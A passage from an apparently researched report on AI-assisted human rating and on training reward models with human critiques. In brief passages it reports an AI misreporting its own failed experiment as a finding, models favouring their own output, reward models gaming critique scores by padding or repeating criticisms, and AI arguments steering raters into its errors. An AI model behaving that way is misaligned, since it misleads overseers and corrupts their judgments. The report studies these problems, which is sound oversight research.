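Another experiment more closely resembled the comparisons used to train a reward model. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and they could not run the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy, mainly because the critic missed the bugs.

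McAleese and colleagues also trained models only to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these detectors was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Critics can therefore find specific faults that an overall judgment misses, which is a good reason to run them on some answers that nobody has flagged.

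### Evidence or verdicts

AI critics have improved a great deal since 2024, but people who read better critiques do not necessarily make better judgments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The choice of what to show raters may therefore matter as much as the AI's findings.

Researchers at the same company tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people, whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time.

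The AI did worse than people when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave about 30 more correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

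They then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. The table gives results for the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly worse |
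| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quoted evidence improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Quotes can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, because a rater can read them and reach a different one.

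One success among nine attempts is not strong evidence. If none of the nine had any effect, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one would reach the successful attempt's p-value of 0.023 or lower. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, ratings and confidence reduced their accuracy.

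The combined system achieved the study's best result, 91.3%, with raters who saw the evidence, but some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice. Many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, and the system later reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help.

Better support for showing evidence comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer this often:

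| What came with Theta's wrong answer | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources also made them more likely to follow correct answers, but by less, and made them less likely to follow wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions. But even with sources alone, over two-thirds of people got the question wrong when Theta did. Every version included Theta's answer, which may be why people followed so many of its mistakes.

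### When help makes raters repeat the AI's mistakes

The largest recent test is less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people voting without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all items, the human groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a method that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have been right 78% of the time.

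The researchers tried two ways of helping raters. In one, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in its high-confidence answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

| Accuracy of the human groups | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, three suggested answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
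| All items, smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong, three suggested answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong, smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people could correct its answer on about 7% of all items, down from 12.7%. Their accuracy in recognising detailed unsafe plans as unsafe also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of these drops.

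The suggested answers also tested whether raters could recognise the right one in a list. In some cases Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. The form listed the suggestions in random order and hid which one Sonnet preferred. Raters who picked from the list chose the correct answer 11% of the time on a test of spotting deception and 16% on a test about values in conversation. Picking at random from three suggestions would have been right 33% of the time. Sonnet's arguments seem to have convinced raters of the same wrong answers it preferred.

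These were answers to questions rather than diagnoses of faults, but the result counts against a form that gives a lay rater three possible causes and asks which is right. A developer would do better to have the rater check one factual claim at a time, with a quotation or a search result beside it. In the ibuprofen case, the form could show the results of a search for the journal's name and ask whether the trial appears there. It should not begin by telling the rater that the answer is unsafe. Shi and colleagues also suggest collecting the human judgment before showing any advice, but have not yet tested this on these tasks.

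Dividing the work by the AI's confidence does not reliably solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even the best rule for choosing between human and AI answers did 0.3 points worse, on average, than always using whichever was better on its own. The gain in Google DeepMind's study depended on a confidence score that identified the AI's errors well, and many tasks lack such a score.

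### AI critics as diagnosticians

An AI can also notice that something has gone wrong and blame the wrong cause. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. It detected the failure correctly, but a developer who accepted its diagnosis would have tried to improve the models instead of raising the limit.

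A critic may also be too lenient towards its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If a model looks for the reason a rater flagged its own answer and finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the answer is sound.

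Using another company's model as the critic should help, but perhaps less than adding a person. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while a model's errors correlated with those of unassisted people at 0.41. Specialists are also an imperfect check, since they often disagree about what is wrong.

A developer can test a critic much as they would test a rater, using answers with planted faults and matching versions without them. The developer should record how often the critic names the planted fault and how often it reports a fault in the version that has none. The critic also needs to be able to report that it found nothing. Otherwise it has to give a cause for every flag, and the developer won't learn which flags it could not explain.

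### Flags that nobody can explain

A flag can still be right when neither the rater nor the critic can say what is wrong. Treating such flags as false alarms would have discarded the OpenAI testers' unease about GPT-4o, and simple arithmetic shows what else it would lose.

The example rater flags 135 of 1,000 answers, including 40 of the 50 faulty ones. Suppose a critic proposes causes, and a checker confirms a real fault in 28 of the 40 and rejects every fault proposed for the 95 sound answers that were flagged. That leaves 107 unexplained flags. The last column assumes that a specialist takes 15 minutes per answer and never misses a fault.

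| Answers | Number | Faulty | Share faulty | Specialist hours per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, no confirmed cause | 107 | 12 | 11% | 2.2 |
| Not flagged | 865 | 10 | 1.2% | 21.6 |

An unexplained flag is usually a false alarm, but the flagged answer is still over nine times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one. Reviewing all 107 answers with unexplained flags is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than about nine times as bad as having to do one review, which is easily true of dangerous medical advice. A better critic would explain more of the genuine flags, so a smaller share of the answers with unexplained flags would be faulty. If it explained 36 of the 40 genuine flags, only 4 of the remaining 99 answers would be faulty, and a specialist would need about six hours to find each one.

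The following rule keeps the useful flags without sending every one to a specialist.

1. Keep the flag and label it "unexplained" rather than "false alarm". Do not ask the critic again and again until it names something, because it may eventually invent a fault.

2. Send a specialist every unexplained flag on subjects where a mistake could cause serious harm, and a random sample of the others. The sample has to be random, since picking the flags that look most promising would overstate how many are justified.

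3. Mix in some unflagged answers and do not tell the specialist which are which. Otherwise, the specialist may search harder for faults in flagged answers, or assume that an unexplained flag means nothing.

4. Record how many flags prove justified, separately for each subject and, where there are enough of them, each rater. If 11 of 100 sampled flags are justified, the true share is probably between 6% and 19%. With 3 out of 30, it could be anywhere from 2% to 27%, which is too wide a range to justify ending the reviews.

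5. Review more where many flags prove justified, and fewer where the share falls close to that of unflagged answers. Keep a small sample going in every subject, because a new model may introduce new faults.

Unexplained flags from more than one rater should come first. If two such raters make independent errors, they jointly flag 32 faulty answers and about 10 sound ones. A critic that explains 70% of the genuine flags would leave about 10 of each, so about half of the unexplained joint flags would be justified. If the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, only about 17% would be justified.

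False alarms waste specialists' time, and a developer who acts on them may "correct" sound answers. A model that learns from those corrections could become vague or overcautious. An unexplained flag is therefore a reason to investigate an answer, but not to change it. The answer may still be flawed even if a specialist finds nothing wrong, so it is worth using new critics to recheck answers with unexplained flags as models improve.

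A rise in unexplained flags can also reveal a problem, even when no single flag is convincing. Suppose the same raters judge 1,000 similar answers from a new version of the model, and unexplained flags rise from 107 to 150. If the judgments are independent, chance alone would rarely produce such a large increase. The new version may have a fault that the critic doesn't recognise, or a change in style that makes raters suspicious, and the developer should have specialists look for both before release.

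## Training reward models on verdicts and on explanations

Generative reward models, which write a critique before choosing between two answers, provide the best argument for training on comments as well as verdicts, even though the evidence so far might suggest using verdicts alone. When researchers rewarded these models for covering the points in human critiques as well as for choosing correctly, the models chose better, even on kinds of data for which nobody had written critiques.

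### Correct choices with unsound critiques

A model that guesses which of two answers is better earns the reward half the time, whereas a guess at the answer to a difficult maths problem is almost always wrong. Suppose a model finds the real fault in 40 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 60. It gets about 70 verdicts right, but its critique misses the fault in about 30 of those (43%).

Models can reach the right verdict with an explanation that doesn't match a human's. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' critiques with human ones and counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments did not match the human's closely enough. Among the pairs that each model judged correctly, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model. A critique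 that found a real fault the human had missed would also count as flawed. These are 2025 models, so current ones may do better.

The researchers checked this measure on 49 critiques that they had labeled by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 45 of them correctly when it compared their main arguments with those in a human critique, and 36 without the human critique. The cheaper GPT-5 mini classified 42 correctly with the human critique and 24 without it. The sample is small, but the human critiques clearly gave the AI judges information they lacked. The human critiques must also have been mostly sound, since agreement with a bad critique would be a poor sign of correctness.

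### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

Wang and colleagues used this comparison to train a generative reward model, in a method they call RM-NLHF. GPT-5 mini picks out the decisive arguments in the reward model's critique and in the human's, then calculates an F1 score for how well they match. The reward model gets −1 for an unusable format, 0 for the wrong choice and 1 for the right one. A right choice also gets a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5.

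Few preference datasets contain human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict this reward from the question, the two answers and the critique. MetaRM learned from about 36,000 comparisons with human critiques and then scored the reward model's critiques on about 128,000 comparisons without human ones. The reward model's critiques change during training, so the researchers kept updating MetaRM on new ones. A version they didn't update became less accurate.

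The critique bonus improved accuracy, but by less than the paper suggests. For the smaller of two models, the paper reports average accuracy of 64.8% across seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it. The 64.8% figure leaves out one of the seven benchmarks. With all seven, the average is 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2.

The critiques changed more. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, up from 1,633 with verdict-only training. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. The researchers also used each reward model to train a chatbot. AI judges preferred the RM-NLHF chatbot 52% of the time and the other chatbot 39% of the time. The RM-NLHF chatbot also gave shorter answers.

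Rewarding explanations also gave the model something new to exploit. In early experiments, the researchers rewarded it for the share of the human's points it covered, and it learned to list as many criticisms as possible. When they used F1 as the reward instead, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so they told GPT-5 mini to score repetitive critiques zero.

### Turning critiques into checklists

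RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a score. EnGRICH, which Li and colleagues introduced in October 2026, keeps each critique's individual points and uses them as a checklist, or rubric.

1. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a rubric of specific points, such as "Response A cites a trial that does not exist."

2. A smaller model, the rubric generator, learns to write these rubrics from the question and the two answers alone. It can then write them for comparisons that have no human critique.

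3. Another model, the verifier, learns to check a critique against a rubric. It labels each point "match" if the critique covers it correctly, "missing" if the critique omits it or covers only part of it, and "incorrect" if the critique contradicts it.

4. The reward model writes eight critiques of each pair of answers, each ending in a choice. The verifier's labels determine how good each critique is.

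5. If all eight choices are wrong, the reward model revises one of the critiques with the help of the rubric and the labels. Nobody tells it which answer is better or that its choice was wrong. If the revised critique leads to the right choice, it replaces the original.

6. The rubric generator keeps learning. Where a human critique exists, it earns more for rubrics that rank the eight critiques as the human-derived rubric would. Elsewhere, it earns more for rubrics that give higher scores to critiques with the right choice.

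Once training is over, the reward model works without the other models.

The score in step 4 is called Keypoint-F1. Let m be the number of matching points, u the number missing and e the number incorrect. Of the points the critique addresses, it gets m/(m + e) right. Of all the points in the rubric, it gets m/(m + u + e) right. The harmonic mean of the two shares is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

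With three matching points, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. The next table shows how changing one point affects the score.

| Change to the critique | m | u | e | Keypoint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Remove the incorrect claim | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Add the missing point | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Correct the incorrect claim | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |

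A critique scores higher if it omits a point than if it gets the point wrong, which should discourage guessing. However, e counts only mistakes about points in the rubric, so a critique that invents a fault the rubric doesn't mention keeps the same score.

### The verdict comes first

EnGRICH gives credit for a critique only when the choice is correct. The reward is then 1 + 0.5 × Keypoint-F1, or 1.33 in the example. A wrong choice gets 0, even if the critique matches every key point.

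RM-NLHF has the same rule. When Wang and colleagues removed it, average accuracy across all seven benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. In both methods, therefore, the human verdict decides which choice is right, and the human explanation only helps to rank the critiques that reached that verdict.

This limits the harm from a bad explanation but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a rater correctly prefers the sound ibuprofen answer to the one with the invented trial, but writes only that the faulty answer is "too long". The rubric then has one point, about length. A critique that chooses the sound answer because the other is too long gets 1.5, while one that chooses it because the trial doesn't exist gets 1. If the eight critiques split evenly between the two reasons, the average is 1.25, so training makes the wrong diagnosis more likely and the right one less likely, although the model still learns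 to choose the sound answer.

The gate also makes the method depend on the verdicts. If the rater had preferred the answer with the invented trial, a critique that exposed the trial and chose the other answer would get no reward.

### How much the critiques helped

Li and colleagues trained two small models on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 had human critiques and 48,000 had only verdicts. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

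| Training | Comparisons used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques and verdicts | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdicts only (DPO) | 60,000 | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| Verdicts only (GRPO) | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

DPO trains the model to favour its own assessments that reached the right choice over those that did not. GRPO has the model write several assessments of each pair and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. GRPO alone is the best comparison for EnGRICH, which uses GRPO and adds the critiques.

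EnGRICH beat verdict-only GRPO on all seven benchmarks with both models, by an average of 3.3 points for Qwen and 2.9 for Gemma. Some of the individual gains were small enough to be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to produce gains in all 14 comparisons. The human critiques all came from a dataset called HelpSteer3, yet each model gained only 1.9 points on HelpSteer3's own test. Most of the other gains were larger, so the models had learned more than the habits of one group of annotators.

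Training Qwen to imitate the critiques, however, made it slightly worse than no training. RC-GRPO, the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, splits each human critique into separate reasons and rewards the model for matching them. It did no better than verdict-only GRPO, though it could use only the 12,000 comparisons with critiques. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 comparisons but gained only 0.3 points for Qwen and lost 0.2 for Gemma. It had fewer human critiques here than in its original experiments, and the team that ran this comparison had designed a rival method. Still, the result suggests that rewarding similarity to a human critique helps only modestly and unreliably.

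Li and colleagues mention two other approaches. R-Align has an AI judge compare the model's reasoning with a reference explanation. Rubric-ARM trains a rubric writer and a judge together using only verdicts, so a rubric doesn't have to come from human explanations. The judge still needs the rubric writer after training.

To see which parts of EnGRICH mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the averages across the seven benchmarks.

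| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| No revision when all eight choices are wrong | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| Verdicts only on the 48,000 comparisons without critiques | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| No Keypoint-F1 reward | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| Rubric generator stops learning after step 2 | 66.2% | 66.7% |

In the version in the last row, the rubric generator learned only from the human critiques, and the reward model scored 65.9%, about the same as with verdict-only GRPO (67.4%). Nearly all of EnGRICH's advantage depended on letting the rubric generator keep learning, mostly from comparisons that had only a verdict. The explanations supplied possible criteria, and the verdicts helped identify the useful ones.

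The third row conflicts with an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues. In their experiment, rewarding critiques on some comparisons and only verdicts on the rest did worse than rewarding verdicts throughout, and they called the mixture "catastrophic". In the EnGRICH experiment, the mixture did better than verdict-only GRPO for Qwen and about as well for Gemma. A developer with critiques for only part of the data should test both the mixture and verdicts alone.

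EnGRICH's reward model also improved a chatbot's score on following instructions. Li and colleagues trained copies of the same small chatbot with different reward models and gave each copy a strict instruction-following test. The chatbot scored 84.8% before this training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only reward model and 87.1% with EnGRICH's.

### True causes or richer supervision

These gains do not prove that the annotators knew why they preferred an answer. There are at least three possible explanations for them.

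Human critiques may point out real faults that a small model would miss. The best evidence is an experiment that kept the 60,000 verdicts fixed and added 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. Accuracy and the quality of the model's critiques both improved with more human critiques.

Alternatively, almost any sensible checklist might help, because it gives the model more to learn from. When all eight choices are correct, verdict-only training gives all eight critiques the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that pair. Keypoint-F1 gives the critiques different rewards, which would be useful even if the checklist came from a textbook on good writing.

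The third possibility is that some of the benefit came from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the two being trained. It turned the human critiques into rubrics and labeled the examples used to train the verifier. Using more human critiques also gave the smaller models more of Qwen3.7-Max's output, so the experiment that varied the number of critiques cannot separate the effect of the critiques from that of Qwen3.7-Max.

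A developer could separate these explanations by training four reward models on the same verdicts. The first would use human critiques. The second would use critiques that a strong model wrote after seeing only the answers and the verdict. The third would use human critiques after specialists had removed false claims. The fourth would use human critiques attached to the wrong comparisons. If the second model matched the first, the developer could stop paying people to write critiques. If the third did much better than the first, checking human critiques before training on them would be worthwhile. The fourth should do badly, and if it didn't, the content of the critiques would hardly matter.

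None of these versions would test whether a critique gives the rater's real reason. But for training a reward model, that matters less than whether the critique describes the answer accurately.

### Who wrote the critiques

The annotators were more carefully selected than typical nonexpert raters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that NVIDIA built the dataset with over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science and maths answers needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. The requirements for judging general questions were lower, but NVIDIA's contractors still removed people who performed poorly.

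The annotators also gave more thorough feedback than a short comment. They scored each answer on five attributes and said which answer was better and by how much. They justified each answer's helpfulness score in 50–250 words and their preference in another 10–50. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools.

Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most. If four people gave 2, 2, 3 and −1, they would drop the −1. They also dropped any pair whose three remaining judgments differed by more than 2 points. Agreement among the remaining judgments was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which the researchers attribute partly to the filtering.

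Like a majority vote, this filter can discard a correct minority. If the person who gave −1 was the only one to look up the trial, the dataset would lose both the correct verdict and the explanation for it.

Of the 12,000 critiques in the EnGRICH experiment, 48% came from the general pool, 35% from the code and science pools, and the rest from the multilingual pool. The experiment shows that critiques from well-screened annotators can improve training, and about half of those critiques may have come from people with no special knowledge of the subject. It doesn't show that the general pool's critiques would have been enough on their own. A developer could test this by training one model on 4,000 critiques from the general pool and another on 4,000 from specialists, ideally with both groups critiquing the same answers.

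Even careful annotators may not mention everything that influenced their verdicts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes the previous dataset in the series, used a language model to classify what annotators mentioned when they explained their preferences. Only 5.9% of explanations mentioned stylistic factors, which the researchers took as a sign that annotators had followed the instruction to focus on substance. But annotators who know they are supposed to ignore style may also avoid mentioning it when it influences them.

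On a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, a reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English verdicts preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. For a model trained on the multilingual verdicts, the rate fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English annotators may have favoured long answers, or the better answers in the English data may have been longer. Either way, the model learned a preference for length from the verdicts, and a developer who read only the explanations could easily have missed it.

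### Four uses of a stated reason

A developer who has collected reasons can ignore them, treat them as hypotheses, weight them by their measured accuracy, or turn them directly into rewards. An invented example shows how much the choice matters.

Suppose raters flag 100 answers and write "too long" on 60 of them. Edit tests and specialist reviews later show that length was the problem in 15 of the 60. The other 45 had different problems, such as invented sources and missing warnings.

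The riskiest option is to turn each reason into a reward for an attribute. If the developer deducts a point for length from each of the 60 answers, 45 of the penalties (75%) are wrong. The chatbot can easily avoid the penalty by writing less, and it may drop a warning about blood pressure while keeping the invented trial. This would look like progress by the developer's own measure, because answers would be shorter and the penalties would disappear. An attribute reward is safer when the attribute is what the developer wants to control. If users say a chatbot's tone is rude, and the developer wants a tone that users like, their ratings of tone are the right thing to train on.

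Training an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the verdicts alone avoids the 45 wrong penalties. This is sensible when there are many varied comparisons and the reasons are poor. But the model can still learn from the verdicts to penalise length, and the developer will have discarded comments that could have revealed the real problem.

Researchers can also look for causes without asking raters. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace a chatbot's bad response to the training comparisons that probably encouraged it. They represent the response and the comparisons as lists of numbers, then look for a small group of nearby comparisons whose weighted average reproduces the response. They make the reward model unlearn those comparisons and retrain the chatbot on the prompts it answered badly. This could uncover a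 cause that no rater would know about. However, the method doesn't identify what is wrong with a response, so someone still has to recognise that it is bad.

Treating reasons as hypotheses is usually the best option when a wrong fix would do serious harm, because a wrong reason then leads to an extra check instead of distorting the training. The developer could examine 20 of the 60 complaints about length before changing anything. If 5 of them proved correct, the true share would probably be between 11% and 47%, which is enough to rule out length as the explanation for most of the complaints.

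Weighting helps when there are too many reasons to check. In this example, the developer might deduct a quarter of a point for each complaint about length, because a quarter of them were correct. The total penalty falls from 60 points to 15, but 11.25 of those points are still deducted from answers whose length was not the problem. A lower weight makes each mistake smaller, but the developer still needs evidence about the individual answer to tell whether a complaint is mistaken.

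EnGRICH uses reasons to reward critiques, but the verdict still determines which answer should win, so it does not fit neatly into any of these categories. A mistaken complaint about length can teach the reward model to give a bad explanation, but it does not directly lower the scores of long answers.

### Weighting claims by accuracy

Some reasons make a claim that is simply true or false, such as "this source does not exist". If a rater is right about such claims with probability a, whether the claim is true or not, then the rater's answer should have a weight of

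w = ln(a / (1 − a)).

This formula comes from Bayes' rule. A rater with 0.75 accuracy is three times as likely to say "yes" when the claim is true as when it is false, so a "yes" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3. Taking logarithms lets the developer add weights instead of multiplying odds. A "yes" has a weight of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, and a "no" has a weight of −1.10.

| Accuracy | Weight |
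|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |

Suppose a source is as likely to be real as invented, and two independent raters with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.60 both say it is invented. Their weights add up to about 1.5, which gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%, that it is invented. If the less accurate rater disagrees, the total falls to 0.69 and the probability to 67%. Three independent raters with an accuracy of 0.60 have a combined weight of 1.22 when they agree, so they should slightly outweigh one rater with an accuracy of 0.75.

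The result also depends on how common invented sources are. If 5% of the sources are invented, agreement between the first two raters raises the probability that a source is invented to only 19%. That justifies looking up the source but not penalising the answer.

As with hit rates, the developer should measure accuracy separately for each kind of claim, and pool results from similar raters when each has done few tests. Small samples make the weights very uncertain. A rater who gets 15 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 0.53 to 0.89, so the weight could be from about 0.1 to 2.1.

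### Why one rater is not two witnesses

Adding weights is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, and a verdict and a reason from the same rater are not independent in this way. If a rater flags an answer because they dislike it, the same dislike may make them more willing to believe that its source is invented. They may also look for something to justify the flag after making it.

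Suppose the example rater, who has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, judges 2,000 answers. Of these, 100 contain an invented source and the rest are sound. The rater also says whether each source is invented, and is right 75% of the time on both kinds of answer.

| | Invented source | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 100 | 1,900 |
| Flagged | 80 | 190 |
| Rater says the source is invented | 75 | 475 |
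| Flagged, and rater says the source is invented | 70 | 133 |

The flag alone gives a probability of 80/270, or 30%, that the source is invented. If the developer treats the reason as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 3, the probability rises to 56%. But in the last row, only 70 of the 203 answers with both a flag and this reason have an invented source, or 34%.

The stated reason adds so little because the rater gives it for most flagged answers, whether or not it is true. It accompanies 87.5% of correct flags and 70% of false ones. Once the developer knows about the flag, the reason multiplies the odds that the flag is correct by only 0.875/0.70 = 1.25, so its weight should be ln 1.25 = 0.22 instead of 1.10.

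The developer can measure this directly by calculating how often each reason accompanies correct and false flags on test answers. The developer can also ask a second rater about the source without mentioning the flag. That rater's answer can count at closer to full weight, although both raters may still make the same mistake.

The same problem affects datasets such as HelpSteer3, in which each annotator gives both a preference and an explanation for it. The explanation isn't independent evidence for the preferred answer, so a developer shouldn't give a comparison more weight in training just because the explanation sounds convincing. A search showing that the trial does not exist would justify the extra weight much better, because its result doesn't depend on what the annotator thought of the answer.
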